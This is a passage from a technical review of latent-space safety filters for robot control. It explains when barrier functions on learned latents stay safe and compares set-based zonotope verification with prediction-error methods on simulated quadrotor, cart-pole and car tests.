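Safety can sometimes be guaranteed even when a latent leaves out part of the state that defines safety. Much depends on how the missing part changes over time. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a barrier function on a latent also keeps the physical system safe. The barrier needs a margin for errors in the predicted motion of the latent. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) adds a second margin for how much safety can vary among states that share a latent.

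In their example, the latent holds one quantity z and leaves out another, q, which changes at the rate

q̇ = z − a·q.

For positive a, q behaves like the heat in a pan that gains heat at a steady rate and loses it faster as it gets hotter. The true safety margin is 1 − z − q/2, but the filter can compute only 1 − z. Suppose z stays at 0.5 and q starts no higher than 0.8. The filter then always computes a margin of 0.5.

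| a | Highest value q can approach | Lowest true margin | Filter's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 (the highest starting value) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| negative | no limit | no limit | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, engineers can subtract a fixed amount from the reading to allow for the largest possible q, but in the last row no fixed amount is large enough. A runtime monitor that receives only the latent and the actions can't detect the problem, because both are the same in safe and unsafe runs. A pan on a hot plate is like the first two rows because its temperature eventually levels off. But wax left on the plate can overheat before the temperature levels off, so a filter that allowed for the highest possible temperature would have to keep the pan off the plate.

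A world model's prediction accuracy does not reveal whether its latent state is missing information. In the example, the latent leaves out temperature, yet its own motion is perfectly predictable. *Latent Safety Filters* also reports a test in which a cart balances a pole and must not run off its track. The researchers trained 30 encoders as usual and another 30 with an added requirement to preserve the cart's position. With the requirement, the typical error in reading the position from the latent fell from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm, but the latent predictions were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly worse. The experiment used the true state as the encoder's input, so it does not show how easily a camera-based model would learn to preserve the position.

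### Checking the whole consistent set in the latent

Even a latent that preserves everything relevant is only as accurate as the observation behind it. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) applied the worst-case approach to this problem. Its method, *set-based latent verification*, encodes the whole consistent set instead of a single estimate and requires every resulting latent to be safe.

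They represent the set as a *zonotope*, which has a centre c and vectors g₁, g₂ and so on. It contains every point reached by starting at c and adding each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A linear layer of the encoder turns one zonotope into another. The program approximates each curved function between the layers with a straight line and adds vectors to cover the largest deviation from it. The final zonotope is therefore certain to contain the latent of every consistent state, though it may be larger than necessary.

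Safety in the latent is defined by linear functions h(z) = w·z + b, which should not be negative. The lowest value over the zonotope is

w·c + b − |w·g₁| − |w·g₂| − …,

because each vector can contribute its most harmful amount independently of the others. The filter uses this value in the barrier condition instead of the value at the centre.

In the simulated test, a quadrotor carried a load on an 80 cm rod through a gate 1.2 m wide and 1.2 m high. The encoder reduced the 16 state variables to 8 numbers. Wu and colleagues assumed errors of up to 0.05 in positions and speeds and up to 0.02 in angles and their rates of change. On average, this uncertainty lowered the functions for vertical clearance, sideways clearance and load swing by 0.070, 0.017 and 0.006 respectively. A vertical clearance value of 0.05 at the centre would therefore typically fall to −0.02 in the worst case.

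The quadrotor passed the gate without a collision in all five test scenarios with the set-based filter. It did so in one of five when the filter used only the centre, and in two of five with a fixed margin of 0.031 for all three functions. That margin was too small for vertical clearance and about five times too large for the swing. In 135 of 3,324 checks, the centre was safe but the worst case was not.

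The test covered only five scenarios. The filter that used only the centre also failed the easiest one, where the flight became unstable, so missed warnings may not explain all the failures. The result is not a formal guarantee either, because the safety conditions did not hold once Wu and colleagues allowed for the world model's largest error in predicting the next latent, 2.46.

The method also cannot help with the pan of wax. It starts from a bounded set of physical states, which the colour-camera robot cannot form because it has no temperature estimate. The encoder in the test received the 16 physical variables, not images.

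Suppose engineers knew that the wax was between 50 and 90 °C. If the encoder discards temperature, it maps this whole range to a single latent. The worst case over that latent is then the same as the ordinary reading, and the check detects no problem. *Latent Safety Filters* points out that better sensing shrinks the set of states consistent with the sensor data but does not change which states share a latent.

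### Sets built from prediction errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, avoid physical states. After each step, their filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. Recent differences determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in the ball. If the predictions become less accurate, the ball grows and the filter becomes more cautious.

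In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. An earlier filter used an ensemble of networks, as one version of ATOM-CBF does, but the networks' predictions stayed similar and the car hit an obstacle. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, and the filter steered the car away in time.

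Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on replays of recorded runs in which a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. They state that the method does not formally guarantee safety. The search may also include latents that correspond to no physical situation, which can make the filter needlessly cautious.

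The prediction error reveals only mistakes about quantities that affect the latent. If the encoder discards temperature, both the predicted latent and the one computed from the new image leave it out, so the wax can overheat while the error stays small.
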